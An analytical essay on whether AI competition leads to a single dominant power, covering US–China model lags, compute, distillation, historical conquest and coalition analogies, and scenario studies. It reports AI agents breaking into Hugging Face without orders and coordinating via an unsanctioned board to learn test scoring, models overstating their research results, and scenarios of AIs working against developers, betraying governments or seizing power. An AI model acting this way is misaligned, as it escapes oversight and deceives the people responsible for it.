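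A model can score close to the leader on one benchmark and far behind on another. In early October, Bloomberg Intelligence reported that Chinese models were 3 per cent behind US models on LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year. According to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026), DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4. Three weeks later, an updated version of V4.1 Flash scored 32 on the new Artificial Analysis index, where the leader scored 58. Harder and less predictable tests are more informative about a race towards AGI, because AI research is itself hard and unpredictable.

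Even the lag in months depends on how it is measured. Most estimates count the months since the leader was as good as the follower is now. scaling01 also estimated how long the follower will take to become as good as the leader is now. The two lags are equal if the follower improves along the same path at the same speed, but the second is longer if the follower improves more slowly. Kimi K3 was about five months behind by the first method. On its existing trend, Moonshot would match Mythos Preview in late December 2026, 8.6 months after Anthropic announced that model.

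The gap also varies by skill, and it may be widest in the skills rivals would need to defend themselves. Britain and the United States jointly tested Kimi K3 and found it significantly weaker than the latest frontier models at cyber tasks (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). In the same month, the model was only four points behind the leader on Artificial Analysis' general index.

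### Open-weight and closed models

*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) estimates that the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January 2026, up from three months in an October 2025 estimate. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so this gap is largely the same as the gap between the United States and China. The open-weight gap looks shorter than the national one partly because the groups measuring them use different tests and count the months differently.

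A rival with enough chips can run open-weight models even if it has no developers of its own, so the open-weight lag limits how far behind in model quality it can fall. The lag is currently between three and six months. This limit holds only while some developer near the frontier keeps publishing its weights, and companies change their minds about doing so. Mark Zuckerberg wrote an essay in favour of open models in 2024, but Meta later moved towards closed ones. Alibaba, whose Qwen models are among the most widely used open ones, has released its large Qwen 4 only as a paid service. Baidu moved towards open models after DeepSeek's success.

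### Compute behind the scores

The gap in compute between the United States and China is much larger than the gap in test scores. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal writes that the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's GPU cluster performance (the combined power of large groups of AI chips) in May 2025, and China had 15 per cent. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined, and that OpenAI outspent them by even more.

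More recent evidence suggests that the imbalance is growing. The latest Stanford figures put private investment in AI at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to one, although this leaves out state funding. Chinese developers have also rented American chips in datacenters elsewhere in Asia, so counting chips by country understates how many they could use. The US Department of Commerce tightened its rules on such rentals in 2026. Tom's Hardware cites reports that datacenters in the region now have idle chips and that Z.ai has postponed releases because it lacks chips. Huawei's forthcoming Chinese alternative, the Ascend 950DT, will perform 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, compared with 50 quadrillion for NVIDIA's Rubin chip.

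Epoch's estimates of the compute that went into training individual models show how little of this appears in the scores.

| Model | Released | Training compute (10²⁴ operations) | Epoch Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 21 | 126 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 500 | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 66 | 150 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 4.2 | 146 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 | 146 |

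GPT-5 took about 16 times as much compute to train as DeepSeek-V3.2 and scored less than four points higher. The figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are speculative, but they would have to be very wrong to change the conclusion. Training methods improve so quickly that DeepSeek could beat GPT-4 by 20 points with a fifth of GPT-4's compute. A developer that trains a few months after the leader benefits from those improvements, and more compute raises scores only gradually.

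A test score also describes one copy of a model, whereas an owner's power depends on how many copies it can run and how long each can think. If two developers had equally good models but one had ten times as many chips, their models would get the same score, but that developer could put ten times as many copies to work on research or on finding flaws in its rival's software. Longer thinking also has a large effect. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 on the Artificial Analysis index at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, which costs ten times as much per task. That difference is larger than the gap between the leading American and Chinese models. A developer with few chips can run its AI at the highest setting for a test, but not for all of its work. For the same reason, a follower that stole the leader's model would match the leader in model quality but not in power.

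### How followers catch up

A follower can learn from the leader in several ways, but Epoch stresses that these narrow the gap only if they help the follower more than the leader. For example, a training method that makes everyone's compute twice as productive leaves a tenfold difference in compute unchanged.

Published research often doesn't favor followers, because leaders read it too, but it does give followers a direction. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI showed in 2024 that a model could learn to reason at length before answering, several rivals built reasoning models within months. DeepSeek trained its version, R1, with perhaps a tenth of the compute. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day it appeared would need about three months of training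 to use it, and the leader would keep improving during that time.

Staff also move both ways between leading and smaller developers. Researchers take what they know from OpenAI to smaller companies such as France's Mistral, but leaders can pay to bring talent back. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there, so staff moves may favour the leaders on balance.

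Theft almost always favours the follower, who has more to gain. Thieves can take methods as well as model weights. In 2024 US prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with copying more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI chips and datacenters while secretly working with two companies in China.

Distillation is probably the most important of these forces today. A developer asks a rival's model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Epoch gives the example of smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family that were trained on answers from DeepSeek's R1.

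| Model | Parameters in use at once | Competition mathematics (MATH) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The mathematical skill transferred well even to small student models, but performance on the broader science questions fell sharply. Distillation takes relatively little data. About 4 billion tokens of R1's output were enough, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. Epoch tentatively concludes that distillation lets a developer achieve what would otherwise take several times as much compute, but does not make up for a tenfold shortage. A student model also needs its own reinforcement learning, which requires chips, to reason well across many kinds of task.

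Accounts differ on how much distillation has helped Chinese developers catch up with American ones. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported that month. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. An unnamed US official said in a November Reuters report that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several. Epoch's estimate fits the second view better, because a several-fold gain in compute from distillation would account for only part of a tenfold gap.

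A leader can also block distillation. Anthropic described stronger defences against it in October, and American developers increasingly hide their models' reasoning, which is the most useful part to copy. Tom's Hardware suggests that such measures could widen the gap with China to nine months. If the gap does widen, the cause will be hard to identify, because restrictions on renting chips arrived at about the same time. The surest defence is for a developer to keep its best model for internal use. It would give up the income from selling the model, but rivals would have no answers to train on. Cotra's proposal to make companies sell the models they use internally would prevent this.

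Of these methods, only theft can bring a follower fully level with the leader, and none can put it ahead. To overtake the leader, a follower has to find something new or get more chips. Epoch doubts that developers short of compute will out-invent the leaders, because testing new methods also takes compute. AI companies use most of the compute they buy for experiments.

### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

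Competition so far would be weak evidence about the future if AI had only just begun to accelerate its own development. One measure of capability, the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete with a 50% success rate, has been doubling about every four months. At that pace, a developer with a three-month lead has systems that can complete tasks about 1.7 times as long as its rival's can. In the growth models, this ratio stays constant unless the doubling time shortens.

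Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. DeepMind's internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate. The model Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and investment in its organisation.

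DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression in an interview published on 29 November. According to The News International, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains. Both accounts could be true. AI might do much of the work behind each new model while progress continues at its old pace, because the remaining problems are harder or because researchers still have to wait for chips. In that case, AI's help would not yet make a lead grow. Kavukcuoglu may also have had newer results in mind, and a company's head has reason to present its progress favourably.

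*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, which Epoch AI published in October, tested invention rather than coding. Epoch asked models to devise a training method as good as one that people had recently found. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the human method. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, Sol achieved 15 per cent of its gain and Fable achieved 2 per cent, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of whether they could have invented it.

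This is only one task, and a model that fails at invention may still save researchers a lot of time. Epoch's April essay described the benefit to frontier companies as noticeable at most and not yet decisive, but predicted that this would change within a few years. Companies with more chips could then run more AI researchers, and the gap in capability might widen even if the gap in chips did not.

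By July 2026 Anthropic's scores on the Epoch index had been rising by 18 points a year, or 25 with scaling01's estimate for Mythos Preview included, while OpenAI's and Moonshot's had each been rising by about 14. This difference could be an early sign of a compounding lead, but a single unusually large training run would also produce one like it, and Mythos is rumoured to have 10 trillion parameters. In October OpenAI was again within a point of Anthropic on the Artificial Analysis index, which is hard to reconcile with a lead that was already compounding.

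Davidson and Houlden's estimates start from AI systems that can replace every human researcher. People still directed the research in 2026, so that year's steady progress does not refute the estimates. It does mean that a lead of a few months has not yet been enough to prevent a company's competitors from catching up.

### The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of its AI agents when, without orders, they broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, investigated and published its account in August.

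METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from each other, had communicated through an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test, not to steal the answers.

The Lag-Attack-Defence model needs estimates of how long a decisive attack and a defence would take. The attack on Hugging Face doesn't provide them because it was not a contest between AGI systems. Hugging Face was not a rival in a race for power, and the agents were not trying to disable it or take over its chips.

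The incident is better evidence about whether many instances can act as one power. Hundreds of agents worked together on a real target although their owner had tried to keep them apart, which suggests that copies may need little preparation to coordinate. About 500 of the agents did not join, so the group was not completely united. The agents were also pursuing a purpose that OpenAI had not given them. A developer in a tense balance with a rival could find that its own agents had started an attack, and the rival might be unable to tell that nobody had ordered it.

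## Historical cases of lasting rivalry and of conquest

No AI developer has yet tried to subdue another, so both sides of the debate draw on the history of states. Those who expect one power to win cite the merging of small states into large ones and the speed of the Spanish conquests. Those who expect several powers to last cite the European state system, which no member has managed to conquer in almost four centuries.

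### From 300 states to seven

When the Peace of Westphalia ended the Thirty Years' War in 1648, the Holy Roman Empire contained about 300 largely self-governing states. About seven sovereign states now cover most of the same territory, and almost all of them belong to the European Union and NATO. Some people who expect AI to produce a single power see this consolidation as a sign of a long-term historical trend.

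Most of the 300 states still existed in 1800, although Austria or Prussia could have overrun almost any of them. They had survived for 150 years because imperial law gave them some protection and each great power objected when another one grew. That balance ended when Napoleon defeated Austria and could redraw the map largely as he liked. Between 1803 and 1806, the bigger German states absorbed most of the small ones.

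Seven still counts as several, though, and the number of states has not fallen everywhere. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now, mostly because empires broke up. The EU and NATO have not turned their members into one power either. France and Germany, which belong to both, no longer expect to fight each other, but each has its own army and could leave either one, as Britain left the EU in 2020.

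### The conquistadors

Kokotajlo uses three examples from the early sixteenth century to argue that a conqueror doesn't need more power than everyone else combined. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, and within about two years he took the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, a city of more than 200,000 people. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, kidnapped the emperor at a meeting and ruled through him. Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand soldiers and sometimes against opponents who had more cannons than he did.

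Better weapons helped Cortés conquer Mexico, but Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors with the same equipment could have done it. He thinks the invaders also had more experience of this kind of conquest. Pizarro could copy Cortés, and the Portuguese had been taking ports along the African coast for a century. He concludes that an AI with only a somewhat better grasp of technology and strategy than its rivals might take over the world in mildly favourable circumstances, even if it began with very few resources.

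By the final assault, Cortés had far more than 500 men. His army had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies, so roughly 1 per cent of it was Spanish. Many of the allies resented Aztec rule and joined him to end it. From their point of view, this was a successful coalition against the dominant power in the region. Afterwards the Spanish broke their treaties and ruled their allies too. The same thing happens in some of the formal models of alliances, where the coalition that brings down the leader produces a new leader.

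An AI with few chips of its own could try something similar by offering to help one human faction against another. Kokotajlo imagines a conflict in which people with AI advisers win, and the advisers then turn out to be in charge.

Readers objected that disease was mainly responsible for the conquests, and one cited Jared Diamond's *Guns, Germs and Steel*. Kokotajlo replied that smallpox reached Tenochtitlan only after Cortés had fled the city in 1520, and that it struck his allies as well. Disease still mattered. It killed the new Aztec ruler, Cuitláhuac, after about 80 days in power, while Cortés was gathering allies for his return. In Peru, an epidemic probably killed the emperor Huayna Capac a few years before Pizarro arrived, and his sons then fought a civil war over the succession. Over the next century, disease killed most of the native population, which made Spanish rule much harder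 to overthrow.

In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo reported that reading history books had not changed his overall opinion. He is probably right that smallpox alone did not defeat the Aztecs. But Pizarro attacked an empire already in crisis, and Cortés won only after an epidemic and a general uprising. Neither case shows that a small force can beat a healthy rival of that size.

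The evidence for superior Spanish cunning also comes largely from the Spanish. The history student Matt Gardiner, in *The Aztec Empire*, warns that the conquistadors' letters and memoirs present the conquest as a just war and treat the native population as childlike. The conquistadors therefore had reason to exaggerate how easily they outwitted the Aztec emperor.

Kokotajlo denies that he picked only the successes, arguing that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas. Other expeditions did fail. Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, of whom four survived. The Mapuche of southern Chile, who had no capital or emperor for an invader to seize, kept their independence into the nineteenth century. Pizarro, by contrast, could command the Inca empire by holding its emperor captive. A developer that runs all its datacenters from one control system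 may be vulnerable in the same way.

Neither plague nor civil war explains Afonso's success, which makes his the best of the three cases for Kokotajlo's argument. But Afonso wanted ports he could supply by sea and did not try to rule the empires behind them. His plan to control the region's trade also fell short. He failed to take Aden in 1513, so the Red Sea stayed open, and by the middle of the century large quantities of spices were again reaching Egypt that way. Portugal kept Goa until 1961 without coming close to ruling India. The nearest equivalent for an AI power would be to control something every rival needs, such as advanced chips. It could gain a lot of money and influence that way without defeating anyone.

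Companies have conquered countries too. In 1757 the British East India Company defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey after his commander, Mir Jafar, had secretly agreed to change sides. By 1765 the company had the right to collect Bengal's taxes. Parliament gradually tightened its control over the company, and the British Crown took over its territories in 1858. An AI company that overpowered a foreign state might end up working for its own government, unless the government had come to depend on it too heavily.

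A weaker country can catch up if it has time, as Japan did. American warships forced it to open its ports in the 1850s, when its weapons were far behind. It copied Western industry and military methods, and in 1905 it defeated Russia. Japan had fifty years to respond to steamships, compared with the two years the Aztecs had to respond to steel and horses. If AI progress is fast, a follower's chances of catching up depend on whether it can copy at the same pace.

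### Coalitions against a leader

In 1700, France under Louis XIV had about 20 million people, nearly three times as many as England and the Dutch Republic together. Those two joined Austria and several smaller states in two long wars against him between 1688 and 1714, and stopped him from uniting the French and Spanish empires. In 1711, the allies' candidate for the Spanish throne unexpectedly inherited Austria. Britain did not want to replace one dominant power with another, so it made peace with France. In Wagner's model, this kind of change of sides protects a weaker party.

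The coalitions against revolutionary France and then Napoleon worked much less smoothly. The first five collapsed between 1797 and 1809, as France defeated their members one after another and the losers made peace separately. Prussia stayed neutral while Napoleon beat Austria and Russia in 1805. A year later it went to war with him and lost most of its army before Russian help arrived. The sixth coalition won in 1814. By then, Napoleon had lost most of an army of about 600,000 men in Russia, and Prussia had copied parts of the French system for raising troops.

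Europe could still defeat France after five failed coalitions because France's lead did not compound quickly. If French power relative to its rivals had doubled every year, it would have grown 32-fold between the collapse of the first coalition in 1797 and that of the second in 1802, and no later alliance would have had a chance. The record of European coalitions is therefore good evidence about rivals whose relative strength changes over decades, but much weaker evidence about a race in which it might change within months.

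Napoleon also found it hard to use what he captured. Conquered and allied countries supplied about half of his army for the Russian campaign, but when he began to lose, Prussian, Bavarian and Saxon troops changed sides. Captured chips have no loyalties, so if AI rivals fought mainly over chips that the winner could keep powered, a victory would strengthen the winner more than a conquered province strengthened Napoleon.

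The state system survived both wars, but some of its members did not. Austria, Prussia and Russia kept the balance among themselves by dividing up Poland, which no longer existed as a state by 1795. In the 1940s, the European powers could not restore the balance without the United States.

In ancient China, a long balance ended suddenly. Seven large states competed for more than two centuries, often forming alliances against the strongest. Then Qin conquered the other six between 230 and 221 BC. Its dynasty fell about 15 years later, but later rulers repeatedly reunited most of the territory. An observer in 231 BC judging by the previous two centuries would have expected the rivalry to continue.

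### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945–1949

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for just over four years, from its first test on 16 July 1945 to the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949 (Asterisk, *How Long Until Armageddon?*). This monopoly is the closest historical parallel to an AI developer with a large technical lead, and the United States did not use it to take control of the world.

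At first it had hardly any bombs. *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, a chapter on the monopoly, gives these estimates:

| Year | American nuclear weapons | Total yield (megatons) |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 |

According to American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002), U.S. planners thought defeating the Soviet Union would take about 400 atomic bombs. The armed forces lacked the parts for that many and lacked the teams to assemble even the few they had.

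Delivering the bombs was just as difficult. Until mid-1948 only 30 to 35 bombers could carry them, and they had to take off from bases abroad to reach Soviet targets. In 1948 a crew of 39 needed nearly two days to assemble one bomb, and all the teams together could prepare two a day, so assembling that year's 50 bombs would have taken 25 days. When General Curtis LeMay took over Strategic Air Command in late 1948, he ordered a practice attack. Half of the 303 runs missed by more than 10,100 feet (about 3 kilometres), too far for a Hiroshima-sized bomb to destroy its target.

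In May 1949 a committee of American officers estimated what an attack on the Soviet Union would achieve if every bomb in the war plan reached its target, in 70 urban areas over about 30 days (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949, *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*). The committee expected up to 2.7 million deaths and a loss of 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industrial capacity, which the Soviet Union could later repair. It did not expect a surrender. It thought the attack would make most Soviet people more united and more willing to fight, and that the Red Army could still advance into Western Europe, at least until it ran short of fuel.

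The threat to overrun Western Europe was the main Soviet deterrent. The Red Army had an estimated 175 divisions, while the Western allies could muster about ten in Europe in March 1949. American estimates of the time the Soviet Union would need to overrun the continent ranged from two to six months. The war plans therefore began with a retreat to Britain and Suez, followed by a slow atomic bombing campaign and eventually an invasion to retake Europe. A state that fell behind in AI could similarly deter the leader with weapons that don't depend on AI.

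The military historian Gentile writes that the idea of preventive war became widespread in the United States after 1945, but that leaders were often cryptic about it because it went against a strong American ideal of never striking the first blow. Nitze (1950) called war a last resort in *United States Objectives and Programs for National Security (NSC 68)*, the policy paper that set the course for a huge rearmament. He thought even a military victory would settle the conflict only partly and perhaps temporarily, because a similar regime could soon return.

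Waiting also seemed sensible to people who expected war. The political scientist George Quester, quoted by a contributor to the online discussion *USA Declares Nuclear Monopoly After WWII*, noted that those most afraid of the Soviet Union had reason to delay a threat until the American arsenal was larger. The stockpile nearly quadrupled between 1947 and 1948 and more than tripled in the next year, so each year's delay promised a much stronger position. But a rival may catch up before the threat is made. American experts had not expected a Soviet bomb before 1952, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Blueprint for Cold War Defense*. Soviet spies had supplied the American design, and the Soviet Union tested its bomb at least two years earlier than expected.

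A fast-growing AI system in the lead would face the same temptation to wait, and it might be just as wrong about how far behind its rival is.

The monopoly did have some influence. *The Soviet Union versus the United States* finds that Stalin avoided direct challenges, accepted having no occupation zone in Japan, and withdrew his troops from Iran in 1946. He blockaded West Berlin in 1948 but backed down when an airlift defeated the blockade. The chapter attributes this caution partly to fear of the bomb, but notes that there is little direct evidence of what Soviet leaders thought about it during the Berlin crisis.

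The United States never had a decisive strategic advantage in these years, as Bostrom defines the term. The case is therefore weak evidence on whether a leader with such an advantage would hold back. It does show that a country with a monopoly on a terrible weapon can still be far from able to dominate. Preparing a decisive attack took longer than the lag, in the terms of the Lag-Attack-Defence model.

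One can object that the United States could have built bombs much faster if it had wanted to dominate, so its restraint came earlier, when it decided how much to produce. This objection has some support, since production problems after the war nearly forced the partial closure of the reactor that made the plutonium. But AI developers have commercial reasons to build systems that could also be used as weapons. A model that is very good at repairing software is likely to be good at attacking it, so a developer could acquire the means to disable its rivals without deciding to.

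The analogy with the atomic bomb is also weakest on speed of deployment. Each bomb needed its own plutonium and aircraft, whereas an owner can run a new hacking tool on thousands of chips within hours. If AI attacks work mainly through networks, the obstacles of 1948 would hardly slow them down, but if they need drones or missiles, someone still has to build those.

### Why Russell's forecast failed

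The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the United States to use its monopoly on atomic weapons to create a world government. Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, shows that from 1945 to 1947 Russell publicly favoured threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic weapons, and thought it would probably give in. By May 1948 he no longer thought the Russians would yield without war, as he wrote in a private letter. A columnist in The Spectator (1947) wrote that one of Russell's talks had shocked some of the liberals in the audience.

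In his 1950 essay "The Future of Mankind", which UnHerd (2021) revisited, Russell predicted that by the end of the century, unless something quite unforeseeable occurred, human life would end, civilisation would collapse after a catastrophic fall in population, or a single government would control all the major weapons. The century ended without any of these happening.

Some people who expect AI to lead to a single power think Russell's forecast was still reasonable. One of them estimates that the chance of nuclear war or something close to world government by 2000 was about 50 per cent. On this view, Russell's mistake was to expect military technology to keep advancing rapidly. Hydrogen bombs were still the most powerful weapons in 2000, and nobody had a reliable defence against missiles. If AI makes technology advance quickly again, the forecast could still come true.

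Critics reply that Russell expected war as soon as the Soviet Union had a large stock of atomic bombs, with or without further inventions. The slowdown also came too late to explain the peace. Economists usually date it to the 1970s, and by then the balance had already survived very rapid changes in weapons. In 1954 the United States tested a bomb about a thousand times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, and both sides soon had missiles that could cross an ocean in half an hour.

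The critics have the stronger argument, but the peace depended on the kind of weapons developed next. Submarines and hardened silos let each side strike back after a surprise attack, and the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences that might have blocked the retaliation. An equally fast change that let one side find every submarine could have ended the balance. For AI, too, the pace of progress may matter less than whether a weaker power can still retaliate after an attack.

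In 2000 the United States was the strongest of several powers, and its relative strength has fallen since. Russia and China could both have answered an American attack with nuclear weapons. These facts count against another defence of Russell, that he was roughly right about a single dominant power because the United States had no serious rival then.

### Whether rivalry can last forever

The general argument for an eventual single power doesn't depend on any of these cases. It is that for rivalry to last, hostile powers would have to keep building better AI and pointing weapons at each other forever, perhaps even in space. Either no lead would ever be large enough for one power to disarm the rest, or whoever was ahead would have to decide against it every time. Proponents think it more likely that a war or an enforceable treaty will end the rivalry, probably within the next 50 years, and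 some want AI development to pause when that happens.

The nuclear peace is limited evidence that a balance between rivals will last. The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, have gone 77 years without a nuclear war. If the risk had been 1 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding war for that long would have been 46 per cent, so the record cannot rule out a risk of that size. Over another 200 years, the same risk would leave only a 13 per cent chance of avoiding nuclear war.

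But the argument leaves out a third possibility, that the powers stay separate but stop being hostile. France and Germany fought three major wars between 1870 and 1945 and are now close allies. Neither country had to disarm the other permanently, although the change did take a devastating defeat and American protection. The 50-year estimate is also only a judgement about the pace of AI, and nothing in the history of states supports a particular date.

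### Holding what the winner takes

Conquerors have to control people as well as places. In January 1923, French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr, Germany's main coal and steel region, to collect unpaid war reparations in coal. German miners and railway workers refused to cooperate, and the occupiers at first got much less coal than before. The resistance lasted about eight months, until Germany's currency had collapsed and its government gave up.

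An AI power could use captured chips at once, but only while people kept the local power plants running. A chip factory would be harder to exploit, because it needs specialised engineers and a constant supply of chemicals and spare parts from several countries. Eight months of resistance by workers would be long compared with the present gaps between developers, and could give the remaining rivals time to unite. The winner would depend less on workers if robots could run and guard the plants. Without robots, it would need the cooperation of many people, as Cortés did.

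## Scenario studies and deterrence proposals

A scenario study describes a possible future step by step, so that readers can see which assumptions lead to which ending. It might show that the ending depends on one committee's vote, or on who owns the chips. It does not measure how likely the ending is. A scenario with twenty steps, each 90 per cent likely given the ones before it, has only about a 12 per cent chance of happening exactly as described.

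*Advanced AI possible futures*, from the European think tank CFG (2025), presents five scenarios. They vary in whether automated research makes AI improve rapidly or progress levels off, and in whether one actor dominates development or several compete. Each scenario has two endings.

Four other studies deal more directly with rivalry between states. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. In July 2026 the same group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040*, whose "Plan A" is a recommendation rather than a prediction. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) works out what states would do if no international agreement stopped them from building dangerous AI. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, an online essay, assigns probabilities to the possible outcomes.

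| Study | Lead | Speed of progress | Attack and defence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | China two months behind | Superintelligence in December 2027 | Thieves succeed, saboteurs mostly fail, people have no defence | The rival AIs merge and kill almost everyone |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | The US loses its lead, then regains it with more chips | Superintelligence in April 2028 | Deadlock, until the US pulls ahead | One power, led by the US |
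| *AI 2040* | A treaty lets China catch up | Superintelligence in 2040 instead of 2030 | Each side can disable the other's chips | Several powers, then a joint order run by AIs |
| *Modeling the geopolitics* | Any lead, which then grows | Very fast once AI does the research | The leader can eventually disarm everyone | One power, a major war, or loss of control |
| *Outcomes* | A secret lead | Even odds of superintelligence by the end of 2031 | The leader may be able to disable nuclear arsenals | One power 17%, several 25%, catastrophe 58% |

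### How *AI 2027* reaches its endings

In the story, China has about 12 per cent of the world's AI compute in mid-2026 and trails OpenBrain by six months. That lag was a good guess, since most estimates put the real Chinese developers four to eight months behind in 2026.

In the scenario AI 2027, Chinese spies steal the weights of the best model at OpenBrain, a fictional US company, in February 2027. They copy a 2.5-terabyte file in pieces from about 25 servers, and the active part of the operation takes less than two hours. But DeepCent, OpenBrain's Chinese rival, has too few chips to make full use of the model, and its research goes at half OpenBrain's pace. By August, DeepCent is two months behind. Its AI multiplies the speed of its algorithmic research by 10, while OpenBrain's multiplies it by 25, so in two months OpenBrain makes as much progress as human researchers alone would make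 in about four years.

OpenBrain's researchers then find signs that their newest model, Agent-4, is working against them. The company has to decide whether to stop using it while DeepCent is only two months behind, and the scenario has a different ending for each choice. In one, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4. The American and Chinese AIs later agree on a joint successor, Consensus-1, which kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other, an oversight committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain switches to a safer but weaker model and has lost its lead by December.

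OpenBrain regains the lead because the US government makes the other American companies sell it most of their chips. This gives OpenBrain half of the world's AI compute, five times as much as DeepCent, and by February 2028 its research multiplier is 200 against DeepCent's 150. Eventually the American AI draws China into a false deal, and the Chinese AI betrays its government and helps install a pro-American one. Compute matters more in this ending than the original lead, which OpenBrain had already used up. If the other companies had kept their chips, the vote for safety might have let China win the race.

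AI progress has been slower than *AI 2027* described. The scenario has OpenBrain doing algorithmic research 50 per cent faster with AI in early 2026, whereas Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up as late as October. In July 2025, its authors had already moved their median forecast for a superhuman AI programmer a year and a half later. But a later date does not determine who wins. *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, a slower scenario by Romeo Dean, one of the same authors, has China getting the decisive advantage.

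Another scenario, on the AI Futures Project's blog, ends with an American AI and a Chinese AI taking the stars and leaving Earth to humanity. A reader complained that it skips the war over chips that would probably come first.

### Buterin's reply

In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects that the story lets the leading AI become enormously powerful while everyone else's defences barely improve. He points out that the characters can cure cancer and ageing by 2029, but a year later have no protection against an engineered disease.

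He estimates that better ventilation and ultraviolet light could cut the spread of an airborne disease fourfold, quick warnings to infected people threefold, and a modest boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut the spread 18-fold, so a disease that each patient would otherwise pass to 15 people would reach fewer than one, and the outbreak would die out. If the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to install the sensors and air filters needed for these defences.

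Buterin makes a similar case for software. If only the attacker has a superhuman bug-finder, they will find many flaws, but if developers have one too, they can remove the flaws before release. He also thinks an imperfect defence might deter an AI that already has a powerful position to lose, if an attack would have a high chance of partly failing.

This depends on three conditions. Local authorities, or AIs that answer to them, must control physical security. The leading AI must be unable to break into all their systems at once. It must also not persuade people that they don't need to defend themselves.

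A commenter on LessWrong's *Vitalik's response to AI 2027* identified the weak point in Vitalik Buterin's argument. In the AI 2027 scenario, the best AIs all belong to one coalition, and they would also design the air filters and secure software he proposes as defences, so they could deliberately design them badly. Buterin's defences need a second-strongest AI that is independent of the strongest. His argument therefore shows how several powers could protect themselves once they exist, but gives less reason to expect that they will exist. He seems to accept much of this, since he wants technology to spread so that nobody gets far ahead, and he favours slowing the most advanced AI through a treaty on hardware.

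### Studies that expect the balance to fail

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* assumes that, once AI does most AI research, whoever has the best AI also improves it fastest, so their lead can only grow. Under this assumption, each superpower races to get a decisive advantage, and the race ends when one of them wins, someone loses control of the AI, or a state that is falling behind attacks before a rival gets that advantage.

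The first assumption leaves no room for followers to catch up by copying, as they have done repeatedly so far, so the absence of a lasting balance follows almost directly from it. For a world in which progress stops before AI can automate research, the study warns that weaker AI could still upset nuclear deterrence or concentrate wealth, but it offers no detailed forecast.

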